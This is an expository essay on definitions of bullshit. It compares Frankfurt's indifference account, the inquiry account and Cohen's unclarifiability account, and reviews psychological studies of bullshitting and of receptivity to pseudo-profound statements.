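Cova argues that the inquiry account also has problems. One of his examples is a French menu that describes fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Its writer wanted diners to be able to work out what they would get, and would never have used that name for venison. Another is a CV in which someone who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes that he was responsible for data management, integration and integrity at a professor's laboratory. Both texts answer the question under discussion, and their writers took care to answer it truthfully, yet many people would call them bullshit.

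These may be bullshit only in the loose sense that covers anything inflated. A defender could also say that the writers imply more than they state, as Bea did with her remark about New York. The CV's writer implies that the job was fairly important and knows that it wasn't, so he is paltering. Cova answers that a fancy menu conveys only a general impression, and that the names would be bullshit even if the writer did mean to mislead. That is plausible for the menu, but the CV seems to imply something fairly definite about the job.

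Cova also thinks the inquiry account covers cases that are not bullshit. Bob has an illness that gives him very good days and very bad ones. He is tired of explaining, so whenever anyone asks how he is, he says "fine" without thinking. He does not care whether the evidence supports his answer, which makes him a bullshitter on the inquiry account. Stokke and Fallis could reply that "How are you?" is often just a greeting, so no question is under discussion. But Bob's friends want to know how he is, and if he lets them think he has answered, it is not so strange to say that he is bullshitting them.

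The exam case is more troublesome for the definition. A philosophy student has heard that other specialists reject his teacher's interpretation of a great philosopher. He does not care who is right, and he gives the teacher's interpretation because it will get him through the exam. Cova thinks it would be very strange to say that he bullshitted his way through, but the definition implies that he did. Stokke and Fallis could deny that exams are inquiries, but then they could no longer count the student in Carson's example, who pads an exam answer, as a bullshitter.

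*Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions* (Gaszczyk 2023) might offer a way round this, because it treats exam questions as a distinct kind of question. According to a widespread view, people should inquire only into what they do not know, but an examiner usually knows the answer already and wants to find out how much the student has learned. The student who repeats his teacher's interpretation gives her accurate evidence of that, and wants to, because his grade depends on it. He would therefore not be bullshitting. But the padding student knows that she has learned very little and wants the examiner to conclude otherwise, which sounds like misleading rather than indifference. So treating exam questions this way removes one counterexample but makes it less certain that the padding student, the case the account was built for, is bullshitting.

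### Carelessness instead of indifference

Some philosophers think the indifference condition is too strict. Briciu discusses an example of Stokke's in which Lisa is planning a fishing trip with two friends. One friend says she really hopes the fishing will be good. Lisa has no idea what the fishing is like, but she excitedly says it is outstanding. Briciu agrees with Stokke that many people would say Lisa is bullshitting. Yet she is not indifferent to the truth, since she badly wants the fishing to be good, and she does not seem to be hiding anything. The inquiry account can count her as a bullshitter because its test is whether she cares what her evidence suggests.

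Briciu goes further and defines bullshit as speaking with carelessness towards the evidence, whatever the speaker's attitude to truth. This covers a man who trusts his gut over the experts and sincerely believes what he says. It also covers a parent who decides from her own reading online that vaccines cause autism, even though she may care more about whether this is true than about almost anything else.

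In a similar definition by Johnson (2010), which Cova quotes, someone is bullshitting if she lets another interest outweigh her impartial interest in what is true and has no good excuse for doing so. An astrologer who wants her predictions to be right might fit this description without being a charlatan.

If carelessness about the truth were enough to make a claim bullshit, most of what people say would be bullshit, because most people repeat things without checking them. Cova imagines John, who generally trusts television documentaries. In one version of the story, John repeats a documentary's claim that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in the other he repeats a claim that it does not work. He takes the same care each time, so if carelessness were enough, both claims would be bullshit, but only the one about curing cancer sounds like it. A defender could answer that trusting a documentary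 is not careless, so John is not bullshitting in either version. But then his claim about curing cancer may be bullshit even though he is not a bullshitter.

Michael Wreen's *A P.S. on B.S* (2013) rejects both Black's account of humbug and Frankfurt's account of bullshit. It instead defines bullshit as "noxious nonsense" (quoted in Easwaran's *Bullshit activities*, 2023). Wreen uses "noxious" to mean worthless or harmful, and "nonsense" to mean something that does not contribute to understanding a topic or is irrelevant to the problem or task at hand. The padding student's sentences fit this definition well whether or not she cared about the truth, because they are true but useless for answering the question. However, the definition also seems to include many ordinary lies, since a false denial of an accident is harmful and adds nothing to the buyer's knowledge.

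Easwaran replies that we already have the word "nonsense" for this, so it is more useful to reserve "bullshit" for something that depends on the speaker's state of mind, as lying does. On his account, a speaker can bullshit in two ways. Her main aim may be something other than getting the hearer to take her word for what she says, as with the orator who wants to seem patriotic. Or she may want the hearer to believe her but have no belief either way about whether what she says is true, as with the seller who never checked.

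This account makes lying and bullshitting mutually exclusive. The orator who tells the cherry-tree story is bullshitting, not lying, because her main aim is not to make the crowd believe the story. That is hard to accept if lying is asserting what one believes to be false, but Easwaran is not trying to match ordinary usage exactly. He also suggests that bullshit might come in degrees, depending on how far some other aim outweighs the aim of being believed. That would fit the case of people who post about a political cause partly because they care about it and partly to look good.

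### Speakers with nothing to hide

Frankfurt's concealment condition excludes bull sessions because the participants all know that they are only trying out ideas. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, compares the participants to poker players and to friends who tease each other. In these settings, everyone understands that the usual expectation of truthfulness does not apply. The same is true of jokes, which Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* mentions as speech that can be unconcerned with the truth without being bullshit.

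If we define bullshit as assertion without concern for truth, we can exclude all these cases without requiring bullshitters to hide what they are doing. A comedian does not invite anyone to rely on her story about her mother-in-law, so she has not asserted it. The same is true of remarks in a bull session.

Reitsma describes an agency making a television commercial for a weight-loss pill that nobody has shown to be safe or effective. The commercial implies, without stating, that scientists have approved the pill. Winnie, who works on the commercial, knows this is false. Her colleague Edwina has perfected every word and image without wondering whether the pill works. Reitsma counts both as bullshitters because both deceive by insinuation. This view keeps the deception in Frankfurt's account without requiring indifference. But it fails to distinguish bullshitting from misleading, since Winnie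 is doing much the same as a seller who answers a question about accidents by mentioning an inspection.

Viewers of the commercial know that the agency wants to sell the pill, but they may not know that Edwina never asked whether it works. Frankfurt's defenders can therefore say that she conceals her indifference to truth. They cannot say this about a slogan such as "Because you're worth it", but a slogan like that hardly asserts anything, so it is not a clear case of bullshit in the narrow sense.

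Speakers who show their indifference openly are a bigger problem for the concealment condition. The philosophers Kenyon and Saul discuss Donald Trump and Boris Johnson, who in their view often seem uninterested even in making their falsehoods plausible. If a politician made it obvious that he did not care whether his claims were true, he would not be bullshitting by Frankfurt's test, because he would not be hiding his indifference. Yet he would still be making assertions, and some people might rely on them. Kenyon and Saul point out that a great many people do believe Trump and that he surely knows it. A defender of the condition could say that such a politician hides his indifference from his supporters, if not from everyone. But that works only if he is trying to hide it, and he might not care who notices.

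Carson also denies that a bullshitter must intend to deceive anyone. Suppose the examiner sees that the student is padding her answer but has to give a mark for every true statement. The student knows this and has no hope of fooling him. She still seems to be bullshitting, just as the student who denied cheating to a dean who knew better seemed to be lying. So concealment does not seem necessary for bullshit, though it is probably common, because people who admit that they do not care about the truth are less likely to get what they want.

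### Epistemic insouciance

All these definitions apply to single remarks, but the philosopher Quassim Cassam is more interested in the people who make them. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019) he describes "epistemic insouciance", a casual lack of concern about whether one's beliefs fit the facts or the evidence. Cassam considers it a vice because it gets in the way of acquiring, keeping and sharing knowledge. He classes it as a vice of attitude, and a person may have it about some subjects but not others, so a mechanic could be insouciant about politics but very careful about brakes.

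This helps to explain behaviour that a definition of single acts leaves out. If the seller who never checked is insouciant about all her cars, we would expect her not to look up a car's history after selling it, and not to correct herself if she came across the repair bill. We would also have less reason to rely on her next statement, even if her last one happened to be true. A definition of bullshit can classify each of her remarks, but it does not explain why so many of them are bullshit.

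Insouciance also affects what people believe, whereas Frankfurt's indifference condition concerns what they say. Briciu's man who trusts his gut is sincere, so he does not seem indifferent when he speaks. His fault came earlier, when he formed the belief without caring about the evidence. Insouciance does not have to be hidden, so it fits the brazen politician as well as the secretive one.

Frankfurt worried that people who constantly say whatever suits them may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are. Insouciance could result from frequent bullshitting, but it could equally be the cause, since someone who never cared much about the facts would find bullshitting easy.

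A definition of the vice cannot replace a definition of the act, because people sometimes act out of character. A scrupulous accountant may bullshit her way through a wedding speech about a cousin she barely knows, and an insouciant politician may lie carefully when he faces prosecution. We still need to know how each speaker treated the truth on that occasion to decide what they were doing.

### How the definitions compare

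None of the main definitions matches common judgements about every case. The inquiry account matches them best if we accept that the padding student and Lisa are bullshitting. Someone who denies this, as Meibauer does for the student, has less reason to give up Frankfurt's account. Some of the verdicts below come from applying a definition to a case not discussed in the work that proposed it.

| Case | Frankfurt: indifferent and hiding it | Inquiry account: indifferent to answering the question | Stokke and Fallis: not guided by the truth | Easwaran: not aiming at belief, or having no belief |
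|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who never checked | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Liar on the car lot | Disputed | Not bullshit | Bullshit, if she would say "No" only to sell the car either way | Not bullshit |
| Orator who tells the cherry-tree story | Bullshit and a lie | Bullshit and a lie | Bullshit and a lie | Bullshit but not a lie |
| Children who give false directions for fun | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
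| Student who pads her answer with truths | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
| Lisa on the fishing | Not bullshit | Bullshit | Probably not bullshit | Bullshit |
| Fancy menu | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit, if the main aim is to impress |
| Bull session | Not bullshit | Bullshit only if the remarks count as answers | Often bullshit, unless the test covers only assertions | Bullshit, unless it is a different kind of speech act |

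## Can a text be bullshit whatever its author intended?

Nearly all the definitions so far depend on what the speaker had in mind. But someone struggling through an obscure book may call it bullshit without any opinion about the author's motives. In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that such a reader can be right. He thought Frankfurt had described one kind of bullshit and overlooked another, which is common in academic writing and does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

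### The activity and the product

Cohen first meant to use academic examples as counterexamples to Frankfurt, but while writing he decided that he and Frankfurt were interested in different things. The *Oxford English Dictionary* definitions seemed to support this distinction, since they give "nonsense, rubbish" as one meaning of the noun and "trivial or insincere talk or writing" as another. Insincerity depends on the speaker, but a text can be nonsense regardless of who wrote it or why.

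Frankfurt starts with the activity, so for him bullshit is what people produce when they are bullshitting. Cohen starts with the product, and points out that we explain a liar as someone who aims at falsehood, rather than falsehood as what liars aim at. In the same way, we could first define bullshit and then describe a bullshitter as someone who aims at it.

What people produce can differ from what they intended. Sartre's prisoner said something true while trying to lie, and honest people say false things by mistake. Similarly, Cohen thinks that someone can try to write bullshit and produce good sense, and that someone who loves the truth can write bullshit without noticing. Suppose a student reads an obscure passage by a cynical author, believes it and repeats it in her essay. The passage is still obscure, even though she cares about the truth.

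Cohen criticised Frankfurt for calling indifference to truth the "essence" of bullshit after Frankfurt had warned readers that people use the word for all sorts of things. But Cohen did not claim that Frankfurt was wrong about the kind of bullshit he described.

### Text that nobody can make clear

The academic bullshit that interested Cohen is unclarifiable text, which is obscure and cannot be made clear without becoming unrecognisable as what the author wrote. A badly drafted contract is not bullshit in this sense if a lawyer can restate it in plain words. Cohen notes that people defend Hegel or Heidegger against the charge of bullshit by trying to show that the philosopher's writing makes sense. Proving that the philosopher cared about the truth would not help, because his accusers do not doubt that he did.

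Cohen declines to define "clear" and doubts that anyone could do so helpfully, but he says a text can be unclear in more than one way. A sentence may be obscure in itself, or it may be plain while its point is obscure, as some readers find with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand him. It may also be unclear why one statement is supposed to support another.

A text is bullshit if it is unclarifiable, but it can also be bullshit because its argument is grossly deficient in logic or in its handling of evidence. The same is true of speculation that nobody could ever check, such as the claim that sex takes up far more of people's thoughts today than it did a century earlier. In a 2008 address, Cohen wondered whether he would have sunk into "a sea of bullshit" if he had gone to Paris. Lewis points out in *Is There Less Bullshit in For Marx than in Reading Capital?*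 that if Cohen had asserted that he would have, instead of asking, this would have been bullshit by his own standard.

All these texts lack a proper connection to truth, as bullshit does on Frankfurt's account, but Cohen locates the fault in the text itself. The car seller's unchecked "No" is not bullshit in Cohen's sense, because it is clear and the repair bill would show whether it was true.

Good poetry is a problem for Cohen's definition, because it too can be unclarifiable. He could exempt poems because their authors are not trying to contribute to knowledge, but then whether a text was bullshit would depend on its author's intentions. Instead he adds the condition that bullshit must also be unable to suggest worthwhile thoughts. This keeps intentions out of the definition but makes the definition harder to apply, since a passage that suggests nothing to one reader may suggest a good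 deal to another. Easwaran prefers the solution that Cohen rejected. He thinks poetry and academic writing have different aims, and that we should judge each by its own.

### The negation test

Cohen reports a test for unclarity that he credits to Professor Arthur J. Brown. The test counts a sentence as unclear if adding or removing a "not" does not change how plausible it is. Cohen reasons that someone who would react the same way to a statement and its negation has not grasped what the statement says.

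The invented sentence "Memory is the architecture by which absence inhabits the present" could appear in an exhibition catalogue. So could its negation, "Memory is not the architecture by which absence inhabits the present," and it is hard to say what anyone would have to find out to choose between them. By contrast, a reader who knows a little about the French Revolution will find "Bread cost more in Paris in 1789 than in 1785" more plausible than its negation, and a reader who knows nothing about it can still see that old price records would settle the matter.

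People can find a sentence and its negation equally plausible even when they understand both. If someone says that a jar contains an even number of coins, a listener who has not counted them has no reason to think this more plausible than its negation. But only the negation would lead her to expect a coin left over when she sorts the coins into pairs. So when applying the test, it is better to ask whether adding "not" changes what we would expect or do, as Cohen's reasoning suggests, than to ask only about plausibility.

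The opposite mistake is also possible, because a sentence can pass Cohen's test even when the reader does not understand it. Levy, in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023), says he finds a basic claim of quantum physics impenetrable but credible because physicists assert it. He would presumably find its negation much less credible, although he does not understand that either. An admirer of a famous philosopher might treat the philosopher's most obscure sentences the same way. This does not refute Cohen's test, because he claims only that a sentence that fails is unclear, not that every sentence that passes is clear. But the test will work better with readers who do not know who wrote the sentence.

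A sentence that fails the test might still be clarifiable. The invented sentence's author could say it means that bereaved people arrange their homes around the dead. That explanation is clear, but the sentence mentions neither homes nor bereavement, and it could equally be about nations and their monuments. If nothing in the text favours one reading over the other, the author has replaced the sentence instead of clarifying it.

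### What Cohen learned from French Marxism

Cohen had once admired the kind of writing he later attacked. In his twenties he read a lot of work by the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser and his followers. According to Levy, Cohen recalled that he struggled to find any meaning in these texts, and that when he did, he overrated it because finding it had taken so much effort. Althusser's school praised conceptual rigour, but Cohen came to think that the school did not practise it. He later called his discussion group the Non-Bullshit Marxism Group.

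Lewis reports another story Cohen told about his change of mind. Cohen had said that, in Marx's view, a rich capitalist's mistress loves the money itself rather than loving him because of it. A "tough American philosopher" asked him what exactly this meant and how anyone could tell whether it was true. Cohen said he afterwards stopped writing like a poet who puts down what sounds good to him and does not have to defend his lines.

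Lewis finds this account a bit too tidy, since the conversation took place before Cohen read the two books by Althusser that impressed him. He also objects that Cohen never gave detailed criticisms of Althusser's work to support the charge of bullshit. Still, the experience helps to explain why Cohen, who had sincerely admired obscure writing himself, did not blame it on bad faith.

Cohen's main example comes from Étienne Balibar, a former student of Althusser. Balibar describes dialectic as a kind of explanation suited to "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen says the sentence sounds good when read quickly but proves to be a perfect specimen of bullshit when read slowly. He adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

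The example is weaker than Cohen thinks. Balibar could be saying that a dialectical explanation of history is one in which class struggles decide what happens. That is vague, but many historians would deny it, so adding a "not" makes a difference. Cohen could reply that this paraphrase is no longer recognisable as what Balibar wrote, but it seems about as close as most paraphrases of difficult prose. Levy suspects that Cohen's intolerance of bullshit affected how he read such texts.

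### Bullshitters who aim at it and bullshitters who don't

If honest people can produce bullshit, it is not obvious who counts as a bullshitter. Cohen says the word has two senses. It can mean someone who tends to produce a lot of unclarifiable text, for whatever reason, or someone who aims to be unintelligible, perhaps to impress people or to prop up a weak claim. Cohen compares the word "killer", which we use for a weedkiller as well as for a person who intends to kill.

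The philosopher Michael Otsuka gave Cohen an example of someone with the disposition but not the aim. Many academics, perhaps especially graduate students, want to be profound. Even they can see that their clear writing is not profound. Because nobody can easily show that an unclarifiable sentence is not profound, they can go on believing that theirs are, and so end up writing obscurely without trying to.

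Cohen sees no reason to say that such innocent authors are bullshitting, even when what they write is bullshit, but he thinks someone who aims at unclarity and achieves it is bullshitting. His first definition, published two years earlier in 2000, was less generous. According to Lewis, it made bullshit the product of intellectual dishonesty. Under this definition, the bullshitter responds to criticism by shifting to another obscure position to avoid losing the argument, whereas a dogmatist at least openly refuses to change position.

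By 2002 Cohen wanted critics to attack the text rather than its author. He believed that much philosophical obscurity was deliberate, but a critic reading a text usually cannot tell how it came about. Attacking the text also avoids falsely accusing people like Balibar.

### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt replied to Cohen in 2002, and the anniversary edition of *On Bullshit* includes the reply as a postscript. He accepted that there is more than one kind of bullshit. Cohen had called Frankfurt's kind "just one flower in the lush garden of bullshit", and Frankfurt objected only to the metaphor, because bullshit comes from animals, not plants. Reitsma also reports that Frankfurt agreed that some bullshit is a product and not an action.

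Frankfurt was less happy with Cohen's criterion. According to Prospect, he said that Cohen was "hoist by [his] own petard" because Cohen made so much depend on clarity and then refused to define it. Frankfurt also asked how much of a text has to be unclear, and how consistently, before the whole text is bullshit, and how we could know that a text is unclarifiable by nature. A book may seem absurd at first because it is original and complex, and later scholars may work out what it means.

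The complaint about definition is not very damaging. Frankfurt offered only a rough account, and people can often recognise an unclear sentence without being able to define clarity. The worry about original books is more serious, because failed attempts to clarify a text show only that nobody has succeeded yet. This makes it hard to know whether a text is bullshit in Cohen's sense, but such texts could still exist. Frankfurt's account has a similar difficulty, since we cannot observe whether a speaker cares about the truth.

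Frankfurt also argued that unintelligible writing is far less dangerous than indifference to truth, and that Cohen worried too much about its influence outside universities. But this doesn't address Cohen's claim that a text can be bullshit whatever its author intended, which could be true even if such texts did no harm. The comparison matters only for deciding which kind of bullshit to worry about.

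Frankfurt may have been too relaxed even on that question. Prospect's reviewer argues that he underestimated how far literary theory and postmodernism would spread beyond the academy, though she offers more impressions than evidence. The two dangers Frankfurt identifies may also be connected. If readers can't tell what a text claims, they can't ask whether it is true, and those who learn to admire such texts may get out of the habit of asking.

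### Questions, activities and a wider classification

Other philosophers have extended the idea of bullshit beyond statements, and not all of them keep Frankfurt's link to truth. Whitcomb keeps it in *Bullshit Questions* (2023). In one of his examples, clients have lied to a lawyer so often that he no longer cares whether they answer truthfully, but he still asks each new client whether they are innocent. In another, someone asks a question after a talk only to look clever. Neither of them cares whether the answer is true, much as Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care about the truth of her own statements.

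Easwaran extends the idea to actions in general. On his account, every type of act has a characteristic intention, and some also call for a particular attitude. A promise, for example, is meant to make someone expect the promiser to do something, and a sincere promiser intends to do it. An act is bullshit if the person lacks the characteristic intention, or if she has neither the sincere attitude nor its opposite. Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading a software licence intends neither to keep its terms nor to break them, so her promise is bullshit. An airport security check is bullshit if its purpose is to look reassuring rather than to reduce risk.

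On Easwaran's account, truth therefore matters only when the act involves it, as statements and warnings do. He sides with Frankfurt in judging bullshit by the person's state of mind. If an author sincerely tries to be understood but nobody can interpret the result, he says it is not bullshit, although her readers could reasonably think it was. But a speaker who recites correct jargon just to intimidate her audience is bullshitting, even if an expert could explain every word.

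Levy accepts several kinds of bullshit. Frankfurt's kind depends on the speaker's attitude, and it is the only one that requires indifference to truth. The kind that psychologists use in experiments consists of sentences whose grammar makes them seem meaningful, and Cohen's kind is unclarifiable text. Levy thinks we need these other kinds to make sense of the remark that someone "believes his own bullshit", since a person who believes what he says may be sincere. He also warns against judging all philosophy by its truth, because some schools try to change how we see the world rather than state facts about it.

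Even this list may be incomplete. Practical Ethics' *The Weaponization of Bullshit* (2022) counts Wittgenstein's rebuke to Fania Pascal as bullshit. The rebuke was easy to understand, and Wittgenstein made a show of caring about truth in it, so it seems to fit neither Cohen's account nor Frankfurt's. Maes and Schaubroeck also argue that some bullshit fits neither account. But the more cases we add, the closer we come to using the word loosely, for anything we resent.

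### Do the two accounts compete?

Frankfurt's and Cohen's accounts mostly describe different kinds of bullshit. Cohen says that his is not meant to cover every kind, and Frankfurt accepted that there are kinds other than his own. A consultant who fills a report with unclarifiable sentences to impress clients, without caring whether they are true, produces both kinds at once. The car seller's "No" is bullshit only in Frankfurt's sense, and the honest student's obscure essay is bullshit only in Cohen's.

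Another case is the spoof article that the physicist Alan Sokal published in 1996 in the journal *Social Text*, whose editors took it for serious work. Cohen has no doubt that the article is unclarifiable. But Sokal was not indifferent to whether it made sense, because the joke worked only if it didn't. In this respect he resembled the children who send a stranger the wrong way, who are not bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense.

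A reader can look for Cohen's kind of bullshit using the text alone. She can negate a sentence, try to paraphrase it, and ask how one claim is supposed to support the next. She does not need to know the author's motives, but she may need to know a lot about the subject. In 1992 a group of philosophers signed a letter urging Cambridge not to give Jacques Derrida an honorary degree. Levy doubts that most of them knew his work well enough to judge it, and thinks that even reading several of his books might not have been enough. An outsider who cannot clarify a text learns something about it only if people trained in the field cannot clarify it either.

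Frankfurt's kind of bullshit can't be identified from the text alone, since a clear and true sentence may come from someone who never checked it. Obscurity is a reason for suspicion, but an author may also be obscure because she is confused or because her subject is hard. A reader who wants to know whether an author cared about the truth has to infer it from her conduct, such as whether she corrects her mistakes or tells different audiences incompatible things.

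## Why do people bullshit, and what does it do to those who hear it?

Psychologists who study bullshit, like readers who suspect it, cannot directly observe indifference to truth. They usually measure something close to it instead, such as talking without evidence, claiming to know things that don't exist, or finding empty sentences profound. Their results apply to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense only if these measures are close enough to that indifference.

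### Pressure to have an opinion

Frankfurt thought that people bullshit largely because they have to talk about things they do not fully understand. In *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), the psychologist John Petrocelli tested a similar idea in two experiments. He defined bullshitting as communicating with "little to no regard for evidence, established knowledge, or truth".

Petrocelli recruited 594 people online for the first experiment, according to Poynter (2018). They read about a man called Jim who had dropped out of a city council race, and Petrocelli asked them for five possible reasons. Some had facts about Jim and others had none, and some expected people who knew Jim to review their answers, as Quartz reported in *Are you inadvertently encouraging your colleagues to bullshit you?* Petrocelli also told half of the participants that they had to answer and the other half that they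 did not have to.

Participants bullshitted more when they felt obliged to give an opinion and when their readers did not know Jim. The obligation had the stronger effect. The Psychologist reports that people who knew nothing about Jim bullshitted a lot when they felt obliged to answer, even if their readers knew more than they did. Without that pressure, the risk of being caught deterred them.

In the second experiment, participants justified their attitudes to affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The Psychologist describes them as online participants, but Smithsonian Magazine describes them as 234 psychology undergraduates. Petrocelli told them that experts would assess some of their opinions, which they would have to defend in a recorded discussion. People bullshitted less when they expected it to be hard to get away with.

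These results support Frankfurt's guess about what causes bullshit. However, they don't support his remark that it is unavoidable when people have to talk about what they don't know, because participants bullshitted less when they expected someone to hold them to account. The results also suggest that hearers have some influence over how much bullshit they hear. For example, a buyer who presses a car seller for an instant answer is more likely to get an unfounded "No" than one who says he will ask a mechanic.

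Petrocelli's definition, though, treats disregard for evidence and disregard for truth as the same thing, and his first experiment fits disregard for evidence better. Someone who knows nothing about Jim can only guess at his reasons, but she may try to think of likely ones, such as illness or lack of money. She also offers them as possibilities, without asserting that any is true. The experiment shows when people talk without evidence, but not that they wouldn't mind being wrong.

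### Claiming to know mathematics that doesn't exist

The largest study defines bullshitters differently, as people who claim knowledge or expertise they lack. Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), in *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, analysed the answers of 40,550 fifteen-year-olds in nine English-speaking countries to a 2012 international education survey. Students rated how well they knew 16 mathematical concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the concepts, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", were made up.

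Jerrim and colleagues combined each student's answers about the three fake concepts into a score. Boys scored higher than girls in all nine countries, in most by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely scores spread). Richer students scored higher than poorer ones. The gap between the richest and poorest quarters was more than 0.6 standard deviations in Scotland and New Zealand, but less than 0.3 in England, Canada and the United States. Of the eight countries whose averages the researchers could compare, Canada and the United States had the highest and Scotland the lowest.

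A bored student might tick the top box for everything and get a high score without any pretence. The researchers therefore looked at how much effort students said they had put into the test. The average was 7.6 out of 10 in every quarter of the scale, so boredom probably doesn't explain the high scores.

They were less successful in ruling out honest error. In Inverse's *An Alarming Contributor to the Wage Gap?*, Nikki Shure said that because the students had no clear reason to pretend, their answers showed a "disregard for the truth". But the lack of a reason could also mean that they weren't pretending. A student who has learned about proper fractions could sincerely believe that she has also seen proper numbers.

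Other results in the same study make this more likely. Two-thirds of the highest-scoring quarter were confident that they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the lowest-scoring quarter. Even among students of equal measured ability, high scorers were more confident in their mathematics. They were also more likely to say that they persevere with hard problems and that they would consult a map to find their way to a zoo. Some of them may have been trying to look good, but others may have overestimated themselves, and those students may have cared very much whether their answers were true.

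Asking students to explain "subjunctive scaling" would help to separate those who had made an honest mistake from those who were bullshitting. A student who had made an honest mistake would probably notice that she had nothing to say, while a bullshitter would make something up.

### Bullshitting to impress and to evade

Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020), in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, asked people how often they bullshit, without using the word. Each of the 12 items in their questionnaire describes an occasion for bullshitting, and people rate how often they do it from "never" to "a lot / all the time". The researchers tested the questionnaire on three groups of 361, 317 and 300 people recruited online in the United States and Canada.

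The answers fell into two clusters. One, persuasive bullshitting, includes items such as "When I want to impress the people I'm talking to". The other, evasive bullshitting, includes "When a direct answer might get me in trouble". People who do one often do the other, so the researchers also looked at what each type correlated with when they held the other constant. The table gives some of these correlations for the third group. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

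| Measure | Persuasive bullshitting | Evasive bullshitting |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming too much knowledge of political terms, some of them invented | .26 | −.19 |
| Saying they would answer evasively in an awkward situation | −.13 | .17 |
| Saying they would lie in that situation | .22 | .19 |
| Saying they would tell the truth in that situation | .15 | −.17 |
| Score on tests of vocabulary and numeracy | −.27 | .04 |

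All the correlations are fairly weak, but several point in opposite directions, so there do seem to be two habits. The researchers also came close to running the follow-up test that the mathematics study lacked. They gave people statements about politics, some of them invented, and let anyone who agreed or disagreed explain why in writing. But they scored only whether people claimed to have an opinion, not the explanations.

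The second group also filled in a questionnaire about everyday lying. People who said they bullshitted often also tended to say they lied often, with a correlation of .65. Littrell and colleagues still conclude that bullshitting and lying are distinct, because the items in the two questionnaires formed separate clusters and because frequent liars were more accepting of lying than frequent bullshitters were. That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is high enough to suggest that many people do both.

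It is less clear that the questionnaire measures indifference to truth. The first version had an item that came close, "Regardless of whether I actually know what I'm talking about", but the researchers removed it because the answers were too lopsided. Most of the remaining persuasive items are about wanting to look good, and one is about pretending to know more than one does. Someone who avoids a direct answer because it "would hurt another person's feelings" may know the truth and care about it. She resembles Carson's politician, who talks around the question about Roe v. Wade, and neither is bullshitting on Frankfurt's account.

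The questionnaire also relies on people to be honest about their own dishonesty. Littrell and colleagues acknowledge the irony and reply that in earlier research people who admitted to more dishonesty also cheated more when they had the chance.

### Sentences that sound profound

Research on hearers began with a different kind of bullshit. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues asked people how profound they found grammatical sentences that a computer had put together at random from buzzwords. A typical example is "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". The more profound people rate such sentences, the more "receptive" to bullshit they are considered to be.

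More receptive people tended to reflect less and to believe more in the supernatural and in alternative medicine. A later meta-analysis by Sepúlveda-Páez and colleagues, which PsyPost reported, also links receptivity to lower cognitive ability. The speaker may matter less than one would expect. *Evaluating the social perceptions of bullshit versus lying* (Mtengwana, 2025) varied the speaker's social status and whether he belonged to the participants' own group, and neither affected receptivity among the 180 people studied.

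Someone who rates nonsense highly may still be able to tell it from sense. In *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) also asked people to rate sentences meant to be genuinely profound. People who gave high ratings to the nonsense tended to give high ratings to these too. So the researchers distinguished receptivity from sensitivity, which is how much higher someone rates the profound sentences than the empty ones. A reader who rates both kinds generously, but the profound ones more so, might be both receptive and sensitive.

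Pennycook and colleagues concluded that spotting bullshit requires noticing vagueness, not just being generally sceptical. They also thought that a bias towards accepting statements as true might play a part. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) cites newer work that supports the idea of such a bias, in which people receptive to bullshit accepted claims more readily overall but were no worse at telling true claims from false ones.

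Asking people to explain their reasons seems to help a little. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes three studies in which people who had to do this became less receptive to pseudo-profound sentences, but were just as likely as before to accept fake news or bullshit in scientific language. This may be because trying to explain an empty sentence shows readers that it is empty. A false news story has a clear meaning, so they can explain it easily.

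These studies are closer to Cohen's account of bullshit than to Frankfurt's. "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" sounds just as good when negated, so it fails the negation test. Pennycook and colleagues define bullshit partly by its vagueness and partly by the aim "to impress rather than to inform", but their participants judged only the sentences, with no speaker whose motives they could consider. Littrell and colleagues say the sentences are arguably Frankfurt's kind of bullshit too, because the computer chose the words without regard for truth. But the researchers who used them were not indifferent, because they needed the text to make no sense, as Sokal did for his spoof article.

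The car seller's unchecked "No" would be useless in such an experiment because it is short and clear, and nobody would call it profound. A person could be excellent at spotting empty sentences and still believe the seller.

### Are bullshitters easy to bullshit?

People say that you can't bullshit a bullshitter. Some earlier research gave the saying some support by suggesting that good liars are also good at detecting lies, as Young (2021) explains in *It turns out you can bullshit a bullshitter after all*. Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) tested the saying in *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, using three studies with 826 participants in all.

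The saying turned out to be wrong about people who bullshit to impress or persuade. The more often they said they did it, the more susceptible they were to various kinds of misleading information. Differences in cognitive ability and analytic thinking did not explain this. The researchers found no such link for evasive bullshitting, and Littrell told PsyPost that people who bullshit mainly to evade tend to be more analytical and often have kinder reasons.

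The saying may still be true of people who are good at bullshitting, because the score measures how often someone bullshits, not how well. A clumsy bullshitter who tries it all day would score higher than a skilled one who does it only in job interviews.

### Do people judge bullshit less harshly than lies?

Frankfurt thought people are more tolerant of bullshit than of lies and left his readers to work out why. Psychologists have since tested whether he was right, usually by describing a liar and a bullshitter and asking people what they think of each.

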